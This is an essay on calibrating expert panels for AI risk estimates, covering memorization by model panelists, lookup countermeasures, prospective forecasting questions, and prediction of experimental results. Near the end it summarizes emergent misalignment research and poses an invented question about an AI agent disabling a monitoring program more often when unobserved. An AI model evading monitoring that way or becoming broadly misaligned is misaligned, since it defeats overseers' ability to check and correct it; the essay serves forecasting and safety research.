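Some researchers now use language models as panel members. A model may have been trained on text containing the answer to a calibration question, and its account of whether it recalled or estimated the answer isn't always reliable. Question writers can guard against this by using facts published after the model's training data ends, as long as the model can't search the web during the exercise.

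*Scalable Delphi* describes panels of five simulated experts, all run on the same model but with different professional backgrounds. In tests on three cybersecurity benchmarks, the researchers hid one result, showed the panel the rest, and asked it to estimate the missing one. They used GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1, whose data ends in January 2025. Two of the benchmarks, BountyBench and CyberGym, came out in May and June 2025, so neither model could have learned their results in training. An early version of the third, Cybench, came out in August 2024, before both cutoffs.

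The researchers therefore tested for memorized Cybench results in two ways. First, they asked each model for the scores without showing it any other results. The average error was 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the main exercise. If the models had been reciting memorized scores, they should have done about as well without the other results. Second, they looked only at scores published after each model's training data ended. The errors rose slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points, but the differences could be due to chance.

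These checks make it unlikely that memory explains most of the accuracy, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. The second check used only 11 scores for one model and eight for the other, and the error for Claude Opus 4.1 rose by more than a third. The other results could also have helped a model recall a score it could not produce unprompted. Two other models in the study, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, came out after all three benchmarks and might have seen all their results. They did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which suggests that any memorized results gave them little advantage.

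The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. The researchers warn against reading these ranges as confidence intervals. But if the models' 90 percent ranges were equally narrow, the models would score poorly on statistical accuracy despite their accurate best guesses.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) came closer to the classical model. It weighted language models by their performance on calibration questions, but used a logarithmic scoring rule instead of Cooke's two scores. The questions came from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two public collections of multiple-choice questions. In each subject, a random fifth served as calibration questions and the rest as targets. The weighted combination of seven models answered 87.8 percent of the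 MMLU-Pro targets correctly, compared with 83.8 percent for equal weights.

This design can't separate judgment from memory. A model that had memorized part of MMLU-Pro would do well on the calibration questions and on the targets, and the weights would appear to work. Memorization wouldn't help it predict a real target, such as next year's damage from cyberattacks.

Memorization may also vary by subject. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for a sample of MMLU questions and found 67 percent of those in philosophy but 13 percent of those in professional subjects. Rewording questions lowered the models' accuracy by about 20 percentage points in law and ethics but only 2 in history. Zheng and Zhang gave each model a separate weight in each subject, which makes sense if expertise varies but could also give a model more weight in subjects it has memorized.

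*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends testing language models in cybersecurity on tasks written after their training cutoff, altering existing tasks so that memorized solutions no longer work, and reporting each model's version and date. The same precautions suit calibration questions. Using questions written after the cutoff is the most reliable, but the analyst has to find new ones whenever a newer model is added to the panel.

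### Countermeasures

The simplest measure is to ask experts not to look anything up. In DeBell's four studies, a clear instruction reduced the lookup rate on the first obscure question to between 6 and 11 percent. Asking for a promise as well had no consistent effect. But when DeBell combined the instruction and the promise with a reminder to anyone caught looking up an answer, the rate fell to 3 percent, compared with 7 percent for the instruction alone. GESIS, a German social science institute, summarizes a 2023 experiment in which instructions discouraging lookups and explicit commitments worked best. Munzert and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of respondents looked up answers in a US panel that made such a commitment, but they had no comparison group without the commitment.

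Even a low remaining rate of looking up answers can matter on an expert panel. A survey of 1,000 people can tolerate 30 who look up answers, but one such person on a panel of nine could receive most of the weight in the combined judgment. Hanea and Nane therefore advise that each expert on a remote panel answer any questions about settled facts in a live session with a facilitator, such as a video call. The experts can answer the target questions later in their own time. At an hour per expert, a panel of nine would require nine hours of a facilitator's time. Supervision makes searching awkward, but a camera may not show a second screen, and supervision doesn't prevent experts from using answers they already know.

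Time limits are less useful, because a limit short enough to prevent searching would leave experts too little time to think. DeBell reports that most lookups in an earlier study took 33 to 37 seconds, while an expert may need several minutes to think through three percentiles. Response times are also a poor way to detect lookups afterwards. In the German panel, people typically spent over a minute longer on questions they had looked up, but when Munzert and colleagues tried to identify lookups from timing and other survey data, they missed 40 percent of the real ones, and 40 percent of the cases they flagged were false alarms.

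It is better to ask questions whose answers experts can't find. Hanea and Nane report that analysts typically draw on official reports that are not yet public. For an AI panel, an insurer might share claims data, or an evaluator unpublished test results. The analyst has to negotiate access, and readers can't check the answers until the owner publishes them. Anyone who worked on the data has to skip the question. Questions about the future prevent lookup altogether, but the analyst has to wait for the answers.

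Another option is to calculate a figure that nobody has published. From public benchmark records, an analyst could work out the median number of days between a developer's announcement of a score and the first independent test of the same model. An expert can reason about this from experience, but a simple search won't find it. In two of DeBell's studies, replacing an official's name with a photograph reduced lookups from about 10 percent to 1 percent or less, which suggests that a little extra difficulty deters most people. It may deter fewer now that an AI agent can download the records and do the calculation. These questions also take longer to prepare, someone has to check the analyst's arithmetic, and the quantity may confuse experts who never think in those terms.

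Some analysts send experts background literature before the panel meets, and Hanea and Nane warn that it must not contain the answers to the calibration questions. For a panel on AI, a link to a regularly updated page of benchmark results could reveal several answers at once. The analyst should send dated copies instead of links, and search them for the answer to every calibration question.

Disclosure is the main safeguard against insider knowledge and remembered figures. After each question, the analyst can ask whether the expert had already seen the answer or could influence it, and if so, leave that question out of the expert's score. This relies on honesty, and in one of DeBell's studies, only 56 percent of the people who had looked up an answer against instructions admitted it. But experts have less reason to hide knowledge they acquired innocently, especially if disclosure carries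 no penalty. Employees bound by confidentiality should be able to skip a question without explaining why.

Exclusions leave experts with different numbers of questions, and the statistical accuracy score depends on that number. Hanea and Nane describe a correction for comparing studies of different sizes, which would also work within a panel. The analyst keeps each expert's observed shares but sets N in the formula to the smallest number of questions any expert answered. One expert with many exclusions then weakens the evidence about everyone. If several experts know the same answer, dropping the question for the whole panel is simpler.

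Finally, the analyst can check the answers for signs of lookup. One warning sign is an expert whose ranges are far narrower than their colleagues' on the calibration questions but not on the target questions. Another is a narrow range around a figure that its publisher later corrected, such as the 66.3 percent that Epoch AI first gave for OSWorld. The expert may know the subject or remember the old figure, so neither sign is proof, but either is a good reason to ask whether they looked up the answer.

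The variant of the classical model that uses each expert's information score on the target question also limits how much weight an expert can gain by looking up answers, because narrow ranges on the calibration questions no longer add weight. If the expert who looked up all ten answers gave target ranges as wide as A's, their share of the weight would fall from 85 to 40 percent. But the variant doesn't correct the statistical accuracy score, so Expert B, who deserved less than 1 percent of the weight, would still get 45 percent after looking up four answers.

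## Using questions that resolve after the elicitation

Experts can't look up the answer to a question that resolves after the elicitation. If an analyst asks in March how many victims ransomware gangs will name publicly between July and September, a search will turn up only past figures and other people's forecasts, which a good expert would use anyway. Experts with inside information still have some advantage.

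The experts answer the calibration questions and the target questions in the same session. The analyst combines the target answers with equal weights and publishes a provisional estimate. The calibration questions resolve over the following months, meaning their true values become known. The analyst then scores the experts, computes the weights and publishes a second estimate.

By the time the questions resolve, the analyst knows what every expert said about the target. If two sources give different outcomes for a benchmark question, the analyst may also know which choice would raise the final estimate. The analyst must therefore publish the scoring rule before the session, including the source for each answer, the method for choosing the cut-off and the number of questions that must resolve before performance weights apply. The rule should also keep equal weights if the performance-weighted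 combination does no better on the calibration questions.

Someone who has not seen the target answers should settle disputes about outcomes. According to the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved in AI Digest's 2025 survey, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard. On a panel where experts' weights depend on the outcomes, it would be safer for the person who resolves the questions not to forecast at all.

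Hanea and Nane rank domain predictions highest among calibration questions because such predictions share the target's subject and no expert can know the answers. For most AI risk targets, they also require the same kind of work, forecasting. Experts often recognize a question about a settled fact as a test, but a prediction looks much like a target question, so the analyst can mix the two at random. If all the calibration questions are predictions, remote experts don't need supervision, which would save a panel of nine the nine hours of video calls. Suitable data are rare in most fields, but new results on AI capabilities come out every few weeks.

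### Two projects with open questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) already collects answers of this kind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each month for three years, the institute sends them five or six questions about AI. Experts receive up to $2,000 a year and can win prizes for accuracy.

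As the questions resolve, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify its most accurate members and tell everyone how they did. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* adds that the institute wants to see what the most accurate members believe about other topics. This plan uses the idea behind performance weights but doesn't assign any weights. The institute does not appear to have published an accuracy ranking by early December 2026. Murphy and colleagues expect much better evidence when questions resolve in 2027 and 2030, including on whether short-term accuracy is associated with particular long-term beliefs. There was no such association in the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

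LEAP usually asks for 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. An analyst could still use the statistical accuracy formula, with a stated probability of 0.25 for each of the four bins. But the score would not measure how often the true value exceeds an expert's 95th percentile, which matters most when experts are estimating extreme damage.

AI Digest's survey for 2026 covers benchmark scores, company revenues, uplift and public opinion. It accepted entries until January 25, and its questions close on December 31, 2026, so the organizers can score the answers early in 2027. All the questions are optional, which suits a public survey, but an expert panel should require an answer to every question. Otherwise some experts will skip the ones they find hardest.

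### How far ahead to ask

A question needs to cover enough time for something surprising to happen. If a quantity changes by independent amounts each month, the uncertainty about it grows with the square root of time, so a three-month forecast has half the uncertainty of a twelve-month one. Three months is enough for the number of ransomware victims, which can vary widely from one quarter to the next. For a quantity that hardly changes in three months, an expert who repeats the last figure will do as well as anyone. The analyst also has to allow for the delay before publication, because a figure for September may not come out until November or later.

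Results on AI capabilities can surprise forecasters almost immediately. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that a system completes half the time, with length measured in the hours a human expert would need. On January 14, 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast what it would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median in case progress was speeding up.

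In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after the previous record holder. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than the range between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles. A question can't show which of an expert's bins contains the true value when its answer is this imprecise.

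LEAP's members were similarly surprised. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, they forecast the length of the longest tasks that any AI system would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from a record of 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. In late 2025, the median expert had predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after that survey closed.

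All these questions were about the highest result so far, which can only rise. Once it passes an expert's 95th percentile, it stays out of range for the rest of the year. Early resolution helps an analyst who is waiting for weights, but causes a problem if some experts reply before the news and others after it. In AI Digest's 2025 survey, Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 overall but 8th among the 138 people who, like him, had answered before OpenAI announced o3. Collecting all the experts' answers within a few days mostly avoids this problem. The analyst should also include quantities that can fall as well as rise, such as quarterly losses, and spread the questions over several subjects so that one new model doesn't determine the answers to most of them.

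### Sources, fallback rules and retired benchmarks

LEAP's first survey included a question about the best score on FrontierMath at the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The answer is normally the score Epoch AI reports, but the rules also cover several possible problems. If Epoch AI changes the existing problems, the institute will pay for a test on the April 2025 version. If nobody has published a score for a year, perhaps because systems already solve more than 90 percent of the problems, the institute will decide with advice from at least three specialists outside the panel. If systems have trained on the problems, the institute may adjust the result or drop the question.

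Two of these provisions became relevant within 18 months. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Epoch AI corrected or removed 42 percent of the problems, and the best score reached 94 percent by September 2026. The median expert had expected 75 percent by 2030. Going back to the old version would preserve the question the experts answered but bring back the faulty problems, some of which can be marked correct only if a system matches a wrong answer. For a panel lasting a year, a simpler rule is to use the last score published before a change and to drop the question if no such score exists.

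Rules for an official source can be harder to foresee. In August and September 2025, LEAP's members estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports expert medians of 10 percent by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040.

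On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof, which he had produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it has passed several independent checks, as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. There is no readable version, and Alpöge's attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages.

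AI has therefore done what the question describes, but the question may still resolve as "no" for 2027. Its rules require credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. A majority of five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been made without AI. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the Clay Institute won't award the prize until mathematicians understand and broadly accept the proof.

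The prize also requires publication in a qualifying outlet and a wait of at least two years, so the earliest possible date is November 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and coauthor of the LEAP paper, explains that he gave only 2 percent for 2027 because of the waiting period, but 40 percent for 2030. LEAP's wording refers to a report of a solution, not the award of the prize, so the Forecasting Research Institute could perhaps accept an earlier statement from Clay.

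If scoring waits for the prize, the scores for 2027 will favor low probabilities, whatever the expert believed about AI. Mayland's 2 percent would get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. An expert who gave 60 percent because they correctly expected AI to solve a problem in time would get 0.36. Someone who gave 2 percent because they thought AI incapable of original mathematics would do as well as Mayland. Todd, who is also on the panel, calls his own 7 percent "woefully off", though it would score very well under the prize rules.

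Reading rules carefully helps a forecaster, but it has little to do with judging what AI can do. The analyst can separate the two skills by asking about the event itself, such as whether a Lean proof of any of the problems will pass a named check by a certain date.

Another LEAP question will resolve by a vote of the panel in 2030. Panelists forecast what share of them will say then that AI progress has been "rapid". Murphy and colleagues present the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that the forecast share of votes is not the probability of rapid progress. The question would also be a poor one for calibration, because it tests how well experts predict their colleagues' opinions.

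### Experts who leave or change their minds

If experts answer everything in one session, someone who leaves afterwards can still receive a score and a weight. In a panel with monthly surveys, members who miss some surveys are scored on different questions from the others. The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23 percent between the first and second months, then by 4 percent in the third. 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first survey and the eighth, about nine months apart. Retention was good for a voluntary panel, but the people who stay may differ from those who leave.

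Experts should not revise their answers to the calibration questions, because later answers would benefit from later news. They can revise their answers to the target questions, since the decision maker wants their current views, but then weights based on old forecasts are applied to new ones. Todd says that his early forecasts were too low for two reasons. He had put them about halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and he had not appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. Weights based on his earlier answers would penalize him for errors he no longer makes.

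Conversely, an expert may raise every estimate after a surprising year without getting better at judging uncertainty. The analyst can't tell these cases apart without another set of questions, so it is reasonable to keep the original weights and publish the results with both the old and new target answers.

### Estimates that age while the panel waits

LEAP shows how far opinions can move before weights can be computed. In its first survey and again nine months later, members estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that compares it with earlier technologies. Among superforecasters who answered both times, the most common choice moved from "technology of the decade", like credit cards, to "technology of the century", like electricity. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38 to 53 percent.

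Waiting longer does not solve this problem, because the events that best separate good forecasters from poor ones are surprises, and a surprise about AI is also a reason to change the target estimate. If little happens, the March estimate stays current, but the experts' scores may be too similar to justify unequal weights. Surprises make the weights more informative but leave the estimate out of date. The analyst therefore has to plan from the start to ask the target questions again.

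Another way to save time is to recruit experts who have already made forecasts elsewhere. Someone who entered AI Digest's 2026 survey will have a set of scored answers early in 2027. With the expert's permission, an analyst could use that record as a first check, but basing weights on it would be fair only if everyone on the panel had answered the same questions.

### A twelve-month timetable

Suppose a regulator asks in January 2027 for an estimate of the yearly damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks and wants the final report in December.

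| 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| January and February | The analyst writes the target questions and 24 calibration questions, each with a source and a fallback rule. Two outside specialists try them out. The analyst publishes the scoring rule. |
| March 8–12 | All the experts answer all the questions, in random order. |
| March 31 | The regulator receives a provisional estimate with equal weights. |
| April to September | The periods covered by the calibration questions end, a third of them by June 30 and the rest by September 30. Someone outside the panel saves a dated copy of every source. |
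| October | Late figures come in. On October 31, the analyst drops any question that still has no answer. |
| November 8–12 | The experts answer the target questions again, before they see anyone's score. |
| Late November | The analyst computes the weights and applies them to both sets of target answers. |
| December | The regulator receives the final report. |

The analyst starts with 24 questions because some will prove unusable. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions on AI progress, and by June 2023 only 69, or 62 percent, had resolved unambiguously. Some of the others had not reached their resolution dates, so a one-year panel should do better. Even at 62 percent, 24 questions would leave about 15, the minimum Hanea and Nane recommend. The trial run also matters, since LEAP had to exclude a question about AI tutoring in schools from its analysis because so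 many people had misunderstood it.

The experts give their new target answers before seeing the scores, so that those who scored badly don't copy those who scored well. They can still look up the outcomes and estimate their own scores, which is harmless.

Experts A and B from the earlier example can illustrate what the regulator would receive. In March, A again puts 30 percent on damage above a certain amount and B puts 5 percent, and B again ends up with 3 percent of the weight. By November, A has moved to 35 percent and B to 20 percent.

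| | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| March answers | 17.5 percent | 29 percent |
| November answers | 27.5 percent | 35 percent |

With equal weights, the estimate rises by 10 points when the experts are asked again. Applying the weights to the March answers raises it by slightly more. The report should give all four figures. If it gave only the 35 percent figure, the regulator could not tell how much of the increase since March came from new information and how much from the weights.

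## Asking experts to predict the results of experiments

Calibration questions can also come from research that is finished but unpublished, or about to start. The analyst describes a study's design to the experts and asks for their percentiles for one of its results. If the study is finished, its researchers can keep the answer private until everyone has replied, and the analyst can compute the weights the same day. If it isn't finished, the analyst has to wait for the result before computing them, as with any prospective question.

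A question about next year's best benchmark score mainly tests how well experts extend a trend, but a new experiment often has no trend to extend. To predict how much an AI tool will speed up a group of programmers, an expert has to consider how well the programmers know the code, which parts of their work the tool can do, and how long they will spend correcting its output. Estimates of AI risk call for similar reasoning because they also concern situations nobody has measured.

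### Forecasts in social science

Economists have tested this kind of forecasting for years. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 314 academic experts to forecast the results of an online experiment in which people did a simple task for different rates of pay or with different psychological incentives. The experts predicted how much effort people would make under 15 of the treatments. About 550 people took part in each treatment, so average effort was measured precisely. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96 percent of the individual forecasts. Experts were better than non-experts at predicting the amount of effort, but not at ranking the treatments.

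Citations, academic rank, field and experience with the setting were unrelated to accuracy, which is a reason to test experts instead of choosing them by reputation. DellaVigna and Pope also used effort, confidence and demonstrated ability to select a group of non-experts, who outperformed the experts on forecasts not used in the selection. This supports the idea behind performance weights, though only within one experiment.

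Researchers can now collect such forecasts on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where they post a study's design before its results are public. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt analyzed 100 projects from the platform. Forecasters tended to overestimate the effects of treatments, but their average forecasts predicted fairly well which effects would be larger.

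### METR's trial of AI coding tools

Experts were much further off in a well-known AI study. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 software developers. The developers listed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI tools.

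Before the results were out, 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts received a detailed description of the study. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39 percent, and the machine learning experts predicted 38 percent. The developers in the study expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI.

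Experts who relied on earlier research would have expected a speed-up, since two trials with artificial tasks had found time savings of 21 and 56 percent. To predict more accurately, they had to notice how this study differed. Its developers knew their projects very well, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. Becker and colleagues found evidence that both factors contributed to the slowdown.

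The estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The raw average times differed by 34 percent, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression. A calibration question would have to specify whether it means the raw or the corrected figure. Becker and colleagues also asked each expert for only one number, so nobody can compute statistical accuracy scores from the answers.

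METR started a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones, although both confidence intervals include zero. The true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

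An expert who predicted a 20 percent saving was therefore wrong about the tools of early 2025 but may have been right about those available later that year, so a wrong prediction here is weak evidence of a lasting misunderstanding. METR (2025) had already suggested that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a more robust lesson than the finding that AI slows developers down.

### Two studies of AI and biology

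The Forecasting Research Institute has run two forecasting studies on AI and biology, and experts made opposite mistakes in them. The first, summarized in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how this risk would change if AI reached certain levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached levels like this one.

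Most participants expected AI to match the virologists no earlier than 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Epoch AI describes this as underestimating uplift. However, the test measures how well a system answers questions, not what a person can do in a laboratory with its help.

The second study was about a laboratory trial. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to try tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted. The table shows their median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

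| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Virologists | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| All 77 forecasters | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. The results correspond to about five people in the first column and four in the second, so luck affected them. If each novice with a language model had a 10 percent chance of success, there would still be about a one in ten chance that four or fewer succeeded. But luck can't explain an error as large as the virologists'. The comparison between groups of forecasters is also uncertain, since only 17 virologists took part.

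Parry and colleagues scored all participants on 12 questions with known answers. The 15 most accurate people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole group. This difference is small compared with the disagreement within the group, where the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent.

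Someone who generally thinks highly of AI would have predicted the results of the virology test well and those of the laboratory trial badly, so a panel on AI-assisted epidemics needs questions of both kinds.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the results of a future trial would change their estimates of the outbreak risk. If 25 percent of the novices with language models succeeded and 5 percent of the others did, the median estimate would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. An analyst could use the same method to select calibration questions, and should probably leave out any question if no possible result would change the experts' views on the target.

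However, people may not reach the conclusions they say they would. The median expert in the first study said the risk would be 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. The second panel answered after that had happened and still put the risk at 0.3 percent. This panel had different members and used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Emergent misalignment

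In early 2025, a team that included Owain Evans, the director of the nonprofit Truthful AI, published a study in which they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes praised the Nazis. Before the study, few people had thought to ask about this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

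Before publication, the team showed researchers a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the people in this "little survey" did not expect what had happened. Analysts can't calculate a statistical accuracy score from ratings of surprise, but hiding the real result among others keeps experts from inferring it from the question. Experts asked what percentage of a model's answers became harmful can guess that some did. Asking the same question about a model trained on harmless data as well makes that hint less useful.

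The answer to such a question depends heavily on details such as the model and the amount of training data. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the *Nature* version of the study, reports a stronger effect in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, and almost none in GPT-4o-mini. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect was very weak. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models.

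The definition of harm matters too. In the original study, GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and the team counted coherent answers that scored below 30 as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that results depend on the choice of judge and threshold. A usable question therefore has to specify the model, data, judge and threshold.

### People and language models compared

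Comparisons between people and language models give a better idea of how difficult these questions are. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 researchers pairs of ideas from recent AI papers and asked which idea in each pair had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time. Someone guessing at random would usually score between 35 and 65 percent on so few pairs, so the researchers may have had a little skill.

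The individual researchers agreed with the majority 75 percent of the time. Five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 69 percent of the time, so the researchers' agreement is little evidence that they shared a mistaken intuition. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It was right on 64.4 percent of the pairs the researchers had judged. Leading models without this training did no better than chance on the full test of 1,585 pairs.

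Natural scientists also found it hard to predict results, but they could tell which ones they were more likely to get right. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked human experts and language models to predict 405 recent findings in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts were right about 20 percent of the time, and the models 14 to 26 percent. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the findings they considered least predictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent however predictable they thought a finding was.

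This is encouraging for the classical model, which rewards experts for giving wide ranges when they know little. But Sehwag and colleagues needed $336,000 and 7,380 hours of experts' time to prepare the questions, or about $830 and 18 hours per question.

Language models can predict experimental results better than experts in some fields. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that the models beat specialists on a neuroscience test, and that the models' confident answers were more often right.

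For safety research, the closest test is by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*. They wrote more than 5,000 questions on whether fine-tuning a particular model on particular data would make it more prone to a failure such as deception. On a test set in which half the correct answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 was right 51.0 percent. They also built a system in which an AI agent inspects the data and a statistical model combines the agent's ratings with the failure's past frequency and the target model's behavior before fine-tuning. This system was right 69.7 percent of the time, so the outcomes were partly predictable.

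These findings also matter for preventing cheating, because an expert can't look up an unpublished result but can ask a chatbot to predict it. For experiments on AI models, this seems to help little so far without a system built for the purpose, but in neuroscience it could help a great deal. An analyst can put each question to several current models beforehand and, if they predict the result well, ask it only in a supervised session.

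Experimental results are hard to predict partly because they vary by chance. *TasteVal* (2026) repeated 24 machine learning experiments nine times each, changing only the random numbers used in training. From this, it estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of at least 0.211 on its scale. Predicting the best score so far gave an error of 0.561.

Forecasters need to know exactly which number they are predicting. The instructions in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) explicitly ask for the result of one specified run rather than an average over repeated runs. An average over several runs is usually better for a calibration question because it depends less on luck.

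### Choosing the studies

The METR trial, the laboratory trial and emergent misalignment all became well known partly because their results surprised people. An analyst who chooses famous studies will therefore make well-calibrated experts look overconfident. Suppose such an expert gives 90 percent ranges for the results of 100 studies, and ten results fall outside them. If those ten are all among the 20 most surprising studies, and the analyst picks ten of the 20 at random, the expert will miss about five. Ten picked at random from all 100 would include about one miss.

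The analyst should choose studies before anyone knows the results, for example by taking every trial that a few research groups plan to finish in a certain quarter. Trials that find nothing are then as likely to be included as the others. In the test set that Chen and colleagues used, fine-tuning caused the failure in question in only about 22 percent of cases.

Even with a fair selection, some experts may do well by following a simple rule. Someone who always expects AI to have little effect would have done well on METR's first trial and the laboratory trial without understanding either, but badly on the virology test and emergent misalignment. Such rules help less if the set includes experiments that found large effects, small effects and no effect.

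Using many results from one study saves work but adds less evidence than it seems to. In the laboratory trial, a forecaster who overestimated novices in general would make predictions that were too high for both groups. Chen and colleagues found that the training data mattered more than the model or the type of failure, so questions about the same data tend to have similar answers. One or two questions per study is a sensible limit.

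Specialists may also recognize a study from their own subfield because they heard a talk about it or reviewed the paper. Wen and colleagues asked their researchers whether they had read about the ideas, and dropped three of 225 answers for this reason. The share would probably be higher on a panel of AI safety researchers, who often know each other's work.

### Three model questions

The studies in these examples are invented. In a real question, the analyst would fill in the names in brackets and attach a page or two about the study's design.

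> An evaluator randomly assigned 120 computer science students with no security training to use either a search engine alone or a search engine and [AI system]. Each had eight hours to break into a practice network, which takes 12 steps. The students with only a search engine completed 3.1 steps on average. How many steps did the students with the AI system complete on average?

This question is relevant to how much AI helps an attacker, which affects the yearly damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks. It gives the comparison group's result, so experts are not penalized for misjudging how much students can do alone.

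> Researchers fine-tuned five versions of [AI model] on the same 6,000 examples of subtly wrong medical advice. They then asked each version 50 questions unrelated to medicine, 100 times per question. [Judge model] rated every coherent answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. Before fine-tuning, 0.1 percent of coherent answers scored below 30. What was the average percentage over the five fine-tuned versions?

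This question is relevant to loss of control, particularly to how easily a developer could make a system misaligned by accident. The analyst should pair it with a question about correct medical advice, so that experts can't tell from the wording that something went wrong.

> [AI agent] could finish its task sooner by switching off a monitoring program. In 1,000 test runs, a notice said that staff were reading the program's log, and the agent switched the program off in 6 percent of runs. In another 1,000 runs, the notice said that nobody would read the log. In what percentage of these runs did the agent switch the program off?

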